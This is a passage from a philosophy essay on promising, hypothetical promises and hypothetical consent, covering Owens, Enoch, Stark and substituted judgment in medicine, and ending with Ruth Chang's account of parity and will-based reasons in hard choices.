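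One objection to the Trust View is that people invite trust whenever they tell someone something. If Lena tells Keith that she is going to Sweden in May, she seems to invite his trust, but she has no obligation to go. Friedrich and Southwood reply that she invites him to trust only her knowledge of her plans, whereas a promisor invites trust in his character with regard to what he will do. The distinction is reasonable, but it may be hard to tell which invitation a speaker has made without asking whether she meant to commit herself. In that case, the Trust View would need the same intention that Owens requires.

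Friedrich and Southwood also argue that giving someone authority isn't enough to make a promise. In their example, Henry can't find a wife, so he gives a matchmaker, Indira, absolute authority to choose one for him. If he then ignores her choice, they think he may be foolish but doesn't wrong her. Owens could reply that Henry has only asked for help and can dismiss Indira when he likes, whereas Ben can't dismiss Ana. If Henry had really given up the right to change his mind, it would be less obvious that he didn't wrong Indira.

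### Why "he would have promised" transfers nothing

If promising is a power, it should work like other powers, which have no effect until someone uses them. A woman who would have left her house to her niece, but died before signing the will, has not left it to her. The same reasoning applies to Ben:

1. Ben's authority over his Friday morning passes to Ana only if he exercises his power to give it to her.
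2. He exercises this power only by doing something that communicates his intention to give it to her.
3. That he *would* have done this under other conditions doesn't mean that he has done it.
4. Therefore, the fact that he would have promised gives Ana no authority over him.

The second premise follows from the usual understanding of normative powers. *Normative powers without conventions* defends this understanding against Lewinsohn's claim that promising also needs conventions, and argues that communicating the right kind of intention can be enough. The two sides disagree about what makes the act of promising effective, but neither suggests that Ben could do without the act.

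People who reject normative powers can reach the same conclusion. Passi finds it mysterious that anyone could create an obligation by fiat, and argues that Ben is obligated because he deliberately leads Ana to believe that he would wrong her by not driving her. On the Trust View, he is obligated because he invites her to trust him. On both accounts, the obligation depends on something Ben does. If a forecaster tells Ana that Ben would have promised, Ben has neither given her that belief nor invited her trust.

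If hypothetical promises were binding, they could also create conflicting obligations. Suppose Ben would promise Ana a lift if she asked first, but would promise his brother a lift in the opposite direction if his brother asked first. He would never promise both, yet he would owe both lifts without having spoken to either person. More generally, people would owe whatever others could have talked them into promising.

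The same reasoning applies to release. Suppose Ben has made Ana a promise, and a perfect forecaster tells him that she would release him if he rang. He has an excellent reason to ring her, but until she releases him, she still has the right to decide whether to do so.

The argument doesn't show that hypothetical promises are irrelevant. If Ben would have promised because he thinks he ought to help Ana, he may be right. But his reason would then be her need, and she couldn't cancel that the way she could release him from a promise.

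### Implied promises and promises to the dying

People often commit themselves without using the word "promise", which might suggest that committing requires no particular act. Shiffrin thinks friends make most of their commitments implicitly. If a woman tells a friend that she is going to a concert and hopes to see him there, she usually takes on some obligation to turn up, though perhaps a weaker one than a promise would create. She would take on no such obligation by saying the same thing to a stranger on a train. If she only wants to tell her friend about her plans, she may have to add that she can't commit.

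Bennett discusses a case in which a member of a group argues for a plan and thereby commits herself to supporting it if the group adopts it, unless she publicly withdraws. She may not realise exactly what she has taken on. This is hard to reconcile with Owens's claim that nobody promises by accident, unless her commitment is something other than a promise. Friedrich and Southwood allow for either possibility when they discuss lovers who encourage each other's trust without promising anything. If the lovers' obligations are like those of promisors, we can count their behaviour as an invitation to trust. If not, we can reserve that term for explicit invitations.

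In each of these cases, the person said or did something, and could have prevented the commitment by speaking up. An implied promise is therefore an actual commitment. Political philosophers have sometimes used the phrase more loosely. Murphy notes that Grotius relied on the *fiction* of an implicit promise to explain why property customs and civil law bind people. Calling a promise implicit doesn't make it an actual promise if nobody did anything that amounted to promising.

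Promises to the dying raise a different problem, because the person who receives the promise will soon be unable to use it. In Friedrich and Southwood's example, Frank has long wanted his wife, Emily, to make peace with their estranged daughter, but she has refused for forty years. As he is dying, she tells him that she will sort things out and that he can trust her. He thanks her and dies. Friedrich and Southwood think that Emily now has an obligation to Frank, but that it would be very odd to say she gave him authority over her, since they both knew he would never be able to make any decisions about the matter. James S. Taylor makes a similar objection to authority views, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

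Owens could answer that Frank was free to refuse the promise, and that people can value authority without using it. But it would still be unclear who has authority over Emily once Frank is dead. Perhaps nobody does, and so nobody can release her from her obligation. That would fit the common feeling that deathbed promises are especially hard to escape, but it is an awkward result for a theory on which promises serve the promisee's interest in deciding. The Trust View handles this case better, because Emily can betray Frank's trust even though he can no longer give orders.

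However, the case doesn't support the idea that a hypothetical promise can bind. Suppose Frank dies an hour before Emily reaches the hospital, and she would have made the promise if she had arrived in time. Frank's wish and their daughter's needs still give Emily the same reasons to make peace with their daughter. But if she doesn't, she has not broken her word to him. Or suppose a perfect forecaster had told Frank that Emily would make peace. He might have died just as relieved, but Emily would not have given him her word.

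### Objections to the authority interest

Suppose Ana knows from a perfect forecaster that Ben will drive her, and also knows she will want the lift. She will never need to insist on it or release him, so it isn't obvious why she should want the right to do either. Owens suggests that people welcome promises partly because they want others to respect their ability to make decisions that matter to them. Promises can also matter without reassuring anyone, as with the unreliable borrower in the previous section. In a similar case of Shiffrin's, Harold is almost certain a friend will break her promise to keep an embarrassing secret, but Shiffrin thinks the promise still binds her.

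Owens's strongest evidence is the promisor who hates to be bound. He may object to promising even if he would change his plans only when the other person would think it right to release him. He thinks he would lose something by promising, although neither of them would end up acting differently. A sceptic could reply that what Ben loses by promising needn't be of any value to Ana. If she needs a lift to the airport, she might reasonably be content with a forecast that he will drive her. The authority a promise gives seems more valuable to Shiffrin's children, who otherwise have little say in their own lives.

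Another objection is that breaking a promise can't wrong someone whose interests are unaffected. Owens discusses an anthropologist, Maklay, who promises not to photograph a Malay man who fears he would lose his soul. Maklay photographs him while he sleeps, and nobody ever finds out. Owens calls this a "bare wronging", because Maklay wrongs the man without harming him. One could say that it merely seems wrong, because breaking promises usually does harm. Bennett suspects that this explains people's reactions but doesn't settle whether Maklay did wrong. Owens thinks the value lies in being able to create the obligation, not in each act of fulfilling it. It is good for the man to be able to forbid the photograph, and he could not really forbid it if Maklay were free to take it whenever this would do no harm.

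Passi thinks that this misdescribes the man's complaint. People who complain about a broken promise object that an interest the promise protected was neglected, not just that a right was violated. Passi proposes instead that a promise gives someone an opportunity to rely on it later. For example, an unreliable friend, Abe, promises to help an artist set up her exhibition. She doesn't believe him at first, but after he proves punctual and serious she decides not to pay anyone else to help. If Abe had cancelled while she still doubted him, he would have taken back an opportunity he had given her, much like taking back a present. The artist therefore has an interest that Owens's critics can recognise, but she has it only because Abe made the promise.

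The last objection is that Owens's explanation is circular. He says that promises bind because people have an interest in being able to impose obligations on one another, and this seems to assume that they can. Owens admits that we can't describe the authority interest without words like "right" and "obligation", but that doesn't make his explanation circular. Someone can want the right to vote in a country where nobody has it, even though she can't describe what she wants without mentioning voting. The explanation would be circular only if the interest depended on people's already having the power to impose obligations.

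Wanting a power is not enough to have it, as Murphy pointed out in his objection to Raz. Bennett explains that Owens tries to account for the power through social practice. In his later book, Owens holds that an act like Maklay's is a wrong only where people have a practice of treating it as one. If so, a society could seemingly adopt a different practice, in which people owed whatever an accurate forecaster said they would have promised. This might make it easier for people to coordinate, but it would not serve the authority interest, because people would lose the right to make their own decisions without having given it up.

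## Hypothetical consent: when "you would have agreed" counts

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society under fair conditions. He imagined them in an "original position", where they don't know facts about themselves that could bias their choice, such as whether they are rich or poor. He thought the principles they would choose are just. In 1973 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that nobody has actually agreed to these principles. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a pale form of an actual one. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, quotes the argument at length and calls it the "standard indictment" because so many philosophers accept it.

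Dworkin granted that there must be reasons why someone would have agreed to a rule, and that these reasons may also make it fair to enforce the rule against her. But then the reasons justify the enforcement, and the fact that she would have agreed adds nothing. In Stark's example, a man weeds someone's garden without asking and then demands $25, arguing that the owner would have agreed to pay that much. Even if he is right, he has no claim to the money.

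In other cases, hypothetical agreement does seem to matter. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes a patient who arrives unconscious at an emergency room and needs a blood transfusion to survive. Doctors normally need consent for a transfusion. This patient can't give it, but she would if she were conscious, and that seems to help make the transfusion permissible. Enoch also imagines a man about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unstable. A bystander who doesn't speak his language holds him back. The man objects, but he would have agreed if he had known of the danger.

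### Enoch's two objections

Enoch finds two main objections to hypothetical consent in the literature. One generalises Dworkin's point. The power to consent, like Ben's power to promise, has no effect until someone uses it. Similarly, a thirsty person can't drink water that would have been there under other conditions, and a runner who lost a race doesn't get the medal just because she would have won on another day.

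The other objection is that whatever would have led the patient to consent already justifies treating her. Enoch calls this the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the unconscious patient, it goes like this:

1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the fact that the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented in virtue of her underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
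3. The "in virtue of" relation is transitive. If A holds in virtue of B, and B holds in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore, the transfusion is permissible in virtue of her underlying reasons.
5. Therefore, her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

A defender of hypothetical consent accepts premise 1, and the argument is meant to use it against him. He could deny premise 2 by saying that there is nothing in virtue of which the patient would consent. Enoch finds this implausible. We ask what she would decide if she were conscious and well informed because we think she would then be more sensitive to the considerations that matter.

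Premise 3 is harder to assess because "in virtue of" can refer to a cause or to a justification. Suppose the patient would consent only because her horoscope recommended it. The horoscope would cause her consent, but it wouldn't count in favour of the transfusion, so the argument would switch from one meaning to the other. Enoch accepts this, but he doesn't think it rescues hypothetical consent in general. When a philosopher says that a citizen would have accepted the state's authority if he had been rational, the citizen's reasons are supposed to be good ones, so they might justify the state's authority directly.

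Even if the argument is sound, hypothetical consent could still be useful as evidence. Christians who ask what Jesus would do needn't think that an act is right *because* Jesus would do it. Enoch reports Tom Dougherty's suggestion that some everyday cases may work like this, such as when people gently touch a sleeping passenger to wake him at the last stop, on the plausible assumption that he would agree. But if hypothetical consent were only ever evidence, anyone who already knew the patient's reasons could ignore it. Enoch thinks it is sometimes more than evidence, as actual consent clearly is.

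### Different reasons for the same answer

Enoch accepts the Transitivity Argument up to step 4, but denies that step 5 follows. He draws an analogy with solubility. Whether a substance dissolves in water depends on its physical structure, and several different structures might make a substance soluble. Suppose a biologist wants to explain something that would have happened with any of these structures. The best explanation is that the substance is soluble, because the particular structure made no difference. So solubility helps explain what happened even though it depends on something more basic.

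Similarly, the unconscious patient might consent because she fears death, enjoys life, blindly obeys doctors, feels a duty to her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. Suppose the transfusion would be permissible whichever of these was her reason, and impermissible if she would have refused. Then all the permissible cases share her hypothetical consent, which itself helps to justify the transfusion. Actual consent is similar, since a doctor doesn't usually need to know why a patient has signed the form. Enoch adds that a reason for the patient may not be a reason for the doctor. She may be someone who would want the transfusion because she loves life, while the doctor may give it because she would consent, whatever her reason.

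This reply shows only that the Transitivity Argument is inconclusive, and it works better for some hypothetical conditions than for others. If we ask what a citizen would accept *if he were rational*, we may already be asking what good reasons he has, and then those reasons matter after all. Enoch thinks this is a particular problem for David Estlund's theory of "normative consent". *Normative consent and authority* explains that, on this theory, a person who wrongly refuses to accept an authority is under that authority just as if she had consented. But whatever makes it wrong to refuse may be enough by itself to justify the authority. The theory also faces what Estlund calls the "opportunity objection", that someone can't have wrongly refused an authority nobody ever proposed to her.

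### The needle-anxious patient and the Christian Scientist

To show that hypothetical consent sometimes matters, Enoch compares several patients who need a transfusion to survive. One is an unconscious Christian Scientist whose religious commitments rule out accepting blood. Like the original patient, she has neither consented nor refused, and we can suppose that survival would be equally good for both of them. Enoch is still confident that the two cases differ morally. He isn't sure that treating the Christian Scientist would be *wrong*, but he stresses that something can matter morally without settling what is permissible. For example, even if boxing is wrong, it is less wrong to punch someone who has agreed to a match than someone who hasn't.

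Another unconscious patient is so anxious about needles that he would refuse the transfusion if he were awake. Enoch thinks doctors may give it to him anyway. This would be strange if all that mattered was what a patient would say, because he and the Christian Scientist would both refuse.

Enoch considers other ways to explain the difference. One is to ask what the patients would want if they were rational, but we can suppose that he would then lose his anxiety and she would lose her faith. Another is to ask how they will feel afterwards, but her religion may forbid her to accept blood without implying that it is bad to have received it, so she might be happy to wake up alive. And even if both would be upset to find out, it still seems much less bad to hide the transfusion from the anxious man than from her.

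Enoch's own explanation is that the Christian Scientist's refusal comes from a deeper part of her. The anxious man wants to avoid the needle, but he may also want to be rid of that desire, or at least not to act on it. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse blood and to be someone who refuses it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used such desires about one's own desires, called higher-order desires, to explain what it is to identify with a desire. Enoch thinks that treating the Christian Scientist against a commitment she identifies with is an "assault on her self". If the anxious man faints before the doctors can treat him, their main problem is over because they no longer have to hold him down, whereas the Christian Scientist's commitment remains even if she faints.

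Enoch calls the value at stake for her *nonalienation*. A life has this value to the extent that it follows the person's own deep commitments, whether or not they are reasonable. Nonalienation is part of what people mean by autonomy. Her doctor can think that Christian Science is false and still have a reason to respect her refusal. He would have the same reason if she were a Jehovah's Witness, because she would be just as deeply committed to refusing.

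### The weak-willed Christian Scientist

This explanation seems to make hypothetical consent unnecessary again. If doctors should follow a patient's deep commitments, they may not need to ask what she would have said. Enoch replies that the two are closely related, since a person's deep commitments consist partly in what she would choose under certain conditions. He is tempted to say that he doesn't care which of them justifies what the doctors do, because defenders of hypothetical consent get most of what they want either way.

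But he also describes a patient whose hypothetical consent conflicts with his deep commitments. This man is as committed to Christian Science as anyone, but he would give in and ask for the transfusion if he were facing death. Enoch thinks the doctors should give it to him if he is conscious and asks for it. If he is unconscious, his deep commitments count against the transfusion and his hypothetical consent counts in favour. Enoch admits he doesn't know what to say about this case. He suggests that it may differ both from the case of a Christian Scientist who would have held firm and from that of a patient who never had the commitment. If so, hypothetical consent and deep commitments both matter.

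This is fairly weak evidence for hypothetical consent. If the man would ask for blood when he faced death, he may be more deeply committed to living than he realised. In that case, his hypothetical consent would matter only as evidence of what he is committed to. To rule this out, we have to suppose that he would hate himself for giving in. But then many people will find it less obvious that doctors should treat a moment of weakness he never had as a reason to give the transfusion.

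Enoch mentions two other difficult cases. In one, a patient wants to live but believes that her religion forbids her to *consent* to a transfusion, though not to receive one. She would always refuse, but she might be delighted if the doctors went ahead. The other, suggested by Sarah Moss, is a Christian Scientist who would have lost his faith if he had been conscious. Even a correct prediction of each patient's answer would be a poor guide to the patient's present commitments.

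### Sovereignty and the refused salt

Nonalienation can't explain everything people want from autonomy. Enoch imagines asking for the salt at dinner. His daughter refuses to pass it because she is worried about his health. He insists that he understands the risk and wants the salt anyway. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, though salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments. Enoch calls the value at stake *sovereignty*, which concerns who has the last say. If the decision is his, she should respect the one he actually makes, even if he would have decided differently under better conditions.

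Enoch proposes a general test for when something hypothetical can replace something actual, which is to ask why we wanted the actual thing. Hypothetical water fails the test because we want water to drink. We want actual consent partly so that people's lives will follow their commitments, and we can sometimes achieve this by doing what they would have agreed to. But we also want it because some decisions belong to the person concerned, and a decision she never made can't give her the last say. So Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation but can never serve sovereignty. Here is how he applies the distinction to his patients:

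| Patient | Would a transfusion override the patient's actual decision? | Would it conflict with the patient's deep commitments? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious, anxious about needles | Yes | No |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Yes | Yes |
| Unconscious, would have consented | No | No |
| Unconscious, anxious about needles | No | No |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | No | Yes |

The table assumes that the unconscious patients left no instructions. If the Christian Scientist carries a signed card refusing transfusions, she has made an actual decision, so her doctors don't need to work out what she would have said.

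In an example that Enoch credits to Peter Railton, a composer seems to have written a wrong note in a score. A musician who corrects it may be respecting her sovereignty, since she presumably meant to write a different note. But if she is in the room and insists that the note is right, he can't claim to respect her sovereignty by changing it. At most, he can claim to serve her deeper commitments as a composer.

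The medical ethicists Linus Broström and Mats Johansson reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier, in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?* (2007). Bioethicists often say that doctors extend a patient's autonomy by doing what she would have decided. Broström and Johansson ask whether the usual reasons for letting people make their own choices also apply to choices they never make. Deciding for oneself can feel good, but a permanently unconscious patient feels nothing. Making choices helps children learn to choose, but not people with advanced dementia. People are responsible for what they decide, but not for what someone else decides on their behalf. People often know best what is good for them, but much of the benefit of that knowledge is lost when a surrogate has to work out what the patient would have chosen.

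Even if choosing for oneself is good in itself, Broström and Johansson doubt that a hypothetical choice has some of the same value. If a doctor predicts what a competent patient would choose and acts on the prediction without asking her, this seems paternalistic. Paternalism is usually thought to be the opposite of respecting autonomy, not a slightly inferior way of doing it. This is a strong objection to the idea that hypothetical consent is a weaker kind of actual consent. But Broström and Johansson set aside the sense of autonomy that concerns a person's "deepest values", which is close to what Enoch calls nonalienation. So their argument supports his view of sovereignty without showing that a patient's hypothetical choice is irrelevant.

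### Sex, contracts and the state

Enoch thinks sovereignty matters most in sex. If a woman has said no, no claim of the form "but she would have consented if..." makes sex with her permissible, even if she refused because of a desire she would rather not have. He allows that hypothetical consent may matter when nobody has refused. For instance, someone in a long relationship may wake a partner with a touch that would require actual consent in other settings. But transfusions also involve a person's body, so he needs to explain why sex is different. He points out that the transfusion is for the patient's own benefit, and that it may be enough if she doesn't object, whereas sex may require a positive attitude. He also suggests that some of people's deepest commitments about sex are about having the final say. If so, nonalienation itself requires actual consent for sex.

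In a footnote, Enoch suggests that contracts are also much more about sovereignty than about nonalienation. This would explain why Dworkin's objection seems so convincing. The garden owner may even be strongly committed to tidy gardens, but it was up to her whether to hire anyone.

Enoch thinks political authority involves both values, but is especially confident about sovereignty. Suppose a dictator governs in a way that fits everyone's deep commitments, but nobody else has any say. Enoch accepts that the fit counts in the regime's favour, but says it is still a dictatorship. He concludes that theories that base legitimate political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

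Actual consent can also fail to justify an arrangement. Enoch (2020) points out in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that oppressed people sometimes consent to their own oppression, which doesn't make it acceptable. He discusses *adaptive preferences*, which people form in response to restricted options, as when the fox stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. Enoch argues that these preferences are less autonomous if injustice has shaped them. Pettigrew (2024) responds to this proposal in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* Hypothetical consent has the same problem. If injustice has taught a woman to expect very little, perhaps she would agree to a bad arrangement, but this does little to justify imposing it on her.

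The two values may also be connected in a way that hypothetical consent can't reproduce. *How nudging upsets autonomy* applies Enoch's distinction to nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. A person who responds to a nudge may still have the last say and may get what she is deeply committed to, but she doesn't get it *because* she had the last say. The article argues that this connection is part of the value of autonomy. If so, the unconscious Christian Scientist also misses something when her doctors withhold the transfusion, because although they respect her commitments, she hasn't brought about the outcome by deciding.

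### Justification without obligation

Stark defends hypothetical consent by giving it a more limited role. She agrees with Dworkin that it can't bind anyone, but denies that philosophers who use it generally need it to. Most moral principles don't depend on actual consent. For example, a man may not hurt his neighbours even if he never agreed not to. So when T. M. Scanlon tests moral principles by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject them, the test, if it works, shows that people have reason to follow the principles of their own accord. He isn't using it as a substitute for an agreement they failed to make.

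Politics is harder, because states force people to obey. Stark therefore separates whether a political principle is legitimate from whether a particular person has to obey it. Canada's government may be legitimate, but an American in the United States has no duty to follow its laws. Similarly, a person could accept that the Pope's authority is legitimate without choosing to submit to it. On Stark's view, hypothetical consent can show that principles are legitimate, but something else has to show that citizens must obey them and that the state may enforce them.

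Rawls saw this as a natural duty to support just institutions, which people have whether or not they have agreed to anything. But he defended that duty by arguing that people would choose it in the original position. Stark thinks he is entitled to argue this way because the duty is a moral principle, not a political one. Even so, hypothetical choice helps explain why citizens have to obey, though it doesn't show that they have consented. A critic could reasonably say that Rawls has moved the disputed step earlier in the argument.

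Stark also answers Dworkin's complaint that hypothetical agreement adds nothing to the reasons for it. If the people in the original position chose principles *because* the principles were just, we could leave the people out and appeal to justice directly. But Rawls thought the principles are just because people would choose them under fair conditions, so we can't know which principles are just without working out what people would choose. This is a good answer if there is no independent standard of justice, but someone can still ask why those conditions are fair. Stark's answer appeals partly to the equal moral standing of persons, and a follower of Dworkin may suspect that this is what really supports the principles.

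Stark doesn't think hypothetical consent makes government voluntary. Rawls wrote that a society satisfying his principles comes as close to a voluntary scheme as a society can, which Stark calls somewhat misleading. A patient may have an excellent reason to have surgery, but if the surgeon operates against her will, she hasn't had it voluntarily. Enoch similarly holds that an arrangement can fit people's commitments without respecting their sovereignty.

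In *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, Fox (2014) argues that philosophers have given up too quickly on explaining obligation by hypothetical consent. He thinks an obligation binds a person because violating it would undermine her *practical identity*, roughly her understanding of who she is. If she would consent to a principle, given the core principles she already holds, then it belongs to that identity, and breaking it would undermine her self-understanding. This might explain why a committed democrat feels obliged to accept an election result even though she never promised to. But it seems less able to explain what other people may demand of her. If Ben thinks of himself as a helpful person, he may be ashamed of leaving Ana without a lift, but that doesn't give her the right to insist on one.

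### The colleague who wants to be asked

Even where hypothetical consent can count, it matters which hypothetical question we ask. Enoch mentions a case from an unpublished manuscript by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. Someone wants to borrow a book from a colleague who is away. She would gladly say yes if he asked, but she would resent it if he took the book without asking.

She would have consented if he had asked, but this seems to do nothing to excuse him, because he isn't going to ask and she objects to his taking the book *unasked*. Enoch suggests asking what an ideal adviser would recommend for a person as she actually is, instead of what she would do under hypothetical conditions. An adviser who knew how the colleague felt would presumably tell him to leave the book alone or ring her first.

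This suggestion handles the case, but only because the colleague objects. Suppose another colleague is equally generous and wouldn't mind if people took her books without asking. Taking her book doesn't conflict with any deep commitment of hers, so Enoch can say that nonalienation is not at stake. But the book is still hers, and she hasn't decided to lend it. If sovereignty matters for property, the borrower has done something he wouldn't have needed to justify if she had actually consented, though it may be too minor to complain about. It would be more serious if he took her car.

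It also matters whether the person acting could have asked. Doctors can't wake an unconscious patient, so if they don't rely on what she would have wanted, they have to ignore her wishes or let her die. The borrower, however, can ask by email. If Ana takes Ben's car because a forecaster puts the chance that he would have agreed at 99%, she is in the borrower's position. If the forecaster is right, Ben may have no objection to her having the car, but he may still object that she let the forecaster answer for him when she could have called.

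### Is there always a fact about what someone would have decided?

Doctors often ask what patients who can no longer decide for themselves would have agreed to. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, think that most clinical ethicists have at some point wondered what a patient would say if the patient could talk to them now. Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate should make the decision that the patient would have made if competent. Phillips and Wendler (2014) note that critics have attacked this common reading.

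The usual complaint about substituted judgment is that surrogates can't know what the patient would have decided. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, raise the more basic problem that the standard is indeterminate, because it doesn't specify how competent the surrogate should imagine the patient to be. Broström (2007) explains in *The Substituted Judgment Standard* that it also leaves open what the patient believes and values in the imagined situation, her mood, and what is going on around her. Any of these could change her decision. The surrogate might imagine her as she was when she was last competent, or when she was most competent. He might instead ask what someone with her personality would characteristically do, or what she would choose under more favourable conditions than she ever had.

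Suppose a woman with advanced dementia has pneumonia, and her son must decide whether she gets antibiotics. At fifty, when her mind was sharpest, she dreaded dependence and would have refused them. In her last competent year, she had come to enjoy sitting in the garden and would usually have accepted them, though not after a bad night. Her son may know all this and still be unable to say what she would have decided, because the answer depends on whether he should imagine her at fifty or in her last competent year, and after a good night or a bad one.

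A single number might hide this problem. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that the teacher would have accepted at 70%. If there is a fact about what she would have decided, better evidence could move the figure closer to 0 or 100%. But if the forecaster got 70% by imagining her decision in ten different ways and finding that she accepts in seven, learning more about her might make no difference, because somebody still has to choose which of the ten should count. The same is true of software that predicts patients' wishes.

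The problem doesn't arise in every case. Enoch's original patient wants to live, and she would accept the transfusion on any reasonable way of filling in the details. Broström discusses a different objection, that a competent patient often wouldn't be ill enough to need the treatment, so it makes no sense to ask whether she would accept it. He thinks a few clarifications can deal with this. For example, we can ask what the patient would decide, while competent, about treatment for her current condition. Philosophers have also tried to repair the standard with *possible worlds* semantics, on which claims about what would have happened are claims about other ways the world might have been. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, accept that this may avoid the alleged flaw.

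To decide which conditions count, we need to know why hypothetical decisions matter. If they matter for nonalienation, as Enoch thinks, the surrogate should imagine conditions that bring out the desires the patient identifies with and filter out the others. The teacher's son could then disregard what she would have said after a bad night, since she wouldn't have wanted to decide in that mood. But at fifty she may have identified with her fear of dependence just as fully as she identified with her contentment in the garden years later. If her son thinks her most recent commitments should count, he needs a reason to prefer them, and a more accurate prediction of her decision won't provide one.

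## Commitments that create reasons: careers, partners and ways of life

The teacher with dementia had deep commitments both at fifty and in old age, and her son had to choose between them. Someone choosing a career or a partner may have no relevant commitment yet. Ruth Chang thinks that such a person can sometimes create a reason for one option by committing to it, even though nothing else favours it over the others. If Chang is right, a forecaster could know what someone will commit to before that person has the reason the commitment will create.

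### Two careers and a small pay rise

Suppose Ana can become a lawyer on £60,000 a year or a philosopher on £40,000. Law would make her financially secure, and philosophy would give her an intellectually exciting life. She thinks hard about both and concludes that neither would be a better career for her. It is tempting to infer that they would be equally good. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, rejects this inference with the *small-improvement argument*. In Ana's case it goes like this:

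1. Law at £60,000 is neither better nor worse for Ana than philosophy.
2. Law at £61,000 is better for her than law at £60,000.
3. Law at £61,000 is still not better for her than philosophy.
4. If law at £60,000 and philosophy were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. Law at £61,000 would then be better than philosophy, which contradicts step 3.
5. Therefore, law at £60,000 is not better than philosophy, worse than it, or equally good.

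Even a tiny improvement to one option breaks an exact tie. If both careers scored 100 and an extra £1,000 in pay raised law to 100.1, law would be the better choice. But if the law firm rang Ana to offer her the extra £1,000, she would probably find her choice as hard as before.

The argument works only if "better" means the same thing throughout, here better as a career for Ana. If step 1 were about intellectual interest alone, the extra money wouldn't be an improvement. Chang traces the first version of the argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974. Joseph Raz later used it to argue that some options can't be compared at all.

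Chang thinks that Ana's careers can be compared, but that we need a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She calls it *parity*. Two options are on a par if there is a real difference in value between them that doesn't favour either one. This can happen when they are of roughly the same value overall but very different in kind. For example, a teacher might give a B to an original but badly developed essay and to a solid essay that only repeats what she said in class. She may think that neither is better, and also that they aren't exactly equal. Chang matches each relation with a way of responding to it:

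| How the options compare | Is there a difference in value? | Does it favour one option? | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes | Choose the better one |
| Equally good | Only a difference of zero | No | Pick either, perhaps by tossing a coin |
| On a par | Yes | No | Commit to one or drift into one |
| Incomparable | None at all | No | Select one without guidance from reasons |

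Parity, unlike equality, is not transitive. A career in philosophy is on a par with a law job paying £61,000 and with the same job paying £60,000, but the better-paid law job is not on a par with the worse-paid one.

### Ignorance, incomparability and vagueness

A sceptic could say that one career is better and Ana doesn't know which. Suppose the excitement of philosophy is worth between £10,000 and £30,000 a year to her, but she can't tell where in that range it falls. Law pays £20,000 more, so which career is better depends on whether the excitement is worth more than that. Raising the law salary by £1,000 widens the gap to £21,000, which is still inside the range. She would find the choice just as hard after the rise, but only because she is uncertain.

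Chang replies with choices about which people can't easily be wrong. Someone deciding between apple pie and lemon sorbet may find that neither tastes better to her. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't prefer it to the sorbet. If she thinks the improvement is too slight to notice, she can add more cream. She isn't missing any information about how the desserts taste to her. Chang says the same of a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, if all that matters is which hurts more.

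The argument is less secure for careers, because Ana can be wrong about how much she would enjoy the law. Chang answers that people need only practical certainty when they decide, and can sometimes be practically certain that neither option is better and that the two aren't equal. A very good forecaster could help test this. If Ana knew from its forecasts how each career would go, including the hours, friendships and disappointments, and still found neither better, ignorance would be a poor explanation of her difficulty.

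The lack of a common unit for measuring money against excitement also doesn't by itself make the choice hard. There is no common unit for comparing a slice of pie with a lifetime's achievement either, but the achievement obviously contributes more to someone's well-being.

Raz's view that some options are *incomparable* is a more serious rival. Chang objects that people facing hard choices sometimes conclude, rationally, that they have most reason to take one option. Raz tries to explain how this can happen with the example of choosing between a pear and a banana. He thinks wanting the pear doesn't count when we compare the two, but can still make it rational to choose the pear. Chang argues that if the want matters, it should have counted from the start, which would make the pear better, and that if it doesn't matter, bringing it in later changes the question. Raz might reply that choosing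 an option is rational if we have a good reason for it and no decisive reason against it. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a rational choice has to rest on a comparison.

Other philosophers, including John Broome, think that hard choices involve *vagueness*. On this view, there is no hidden fact about what philosophy's excitement is worth to Ana, and every figure between £10,000 and £30,000 is an acceptable way of making "better career" precise. Law is better on some of these figures and philosophy on others, both before and after the rise. This explains the whole pattern without a fourth relation, because the vagueness theorist can say that steps 1 and 3 of the argument are neither true nor false.

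Chang replies that if it were indeterminate what Ana should do, it would always be rational for her to choose arbitrarily, and then we couldn't explain why the choice is hard. Tossing a coin between two careers does seem wrong, but Chang allows Ana to drift into law because it is the path of least resistance, and it isn't obvious why tossing a coin is much worse. The case for parity over vagueness is weaker than the case for parity over equality.

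### Committing and drifting

Philosophers disagree about what makes a fact a reason. In *A Defense of Hybrid Voluntarism*, Davia lists three usual answers, which appeal to normative facts independent of anyone's mind, the person's desires, or her acts of will. Chang's view, *hybrid voluntarism*, is that some reasons come from the will and others, which she calls "given" reasons, don't. For example, the fact that an act would cause needless suffering is a given reason against it, whatever anyone wills.

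Suppose Ana commits to philosophy. Its intellectual excitement was already a given reason to choose it. On Chang's theory, she now puts her will behind that excitement, and it becomes a *will-based reason* as well. The same fact is then two reasons, because it has two sources. Her given reasons left the careers on a par, so the new one can give her most reason to become a philosopher. Chang compares this to inventing a word. A lecturer can make "glig" mean "clearly written, interesting, and insightful", at least for herself, simply by deciding that it does.

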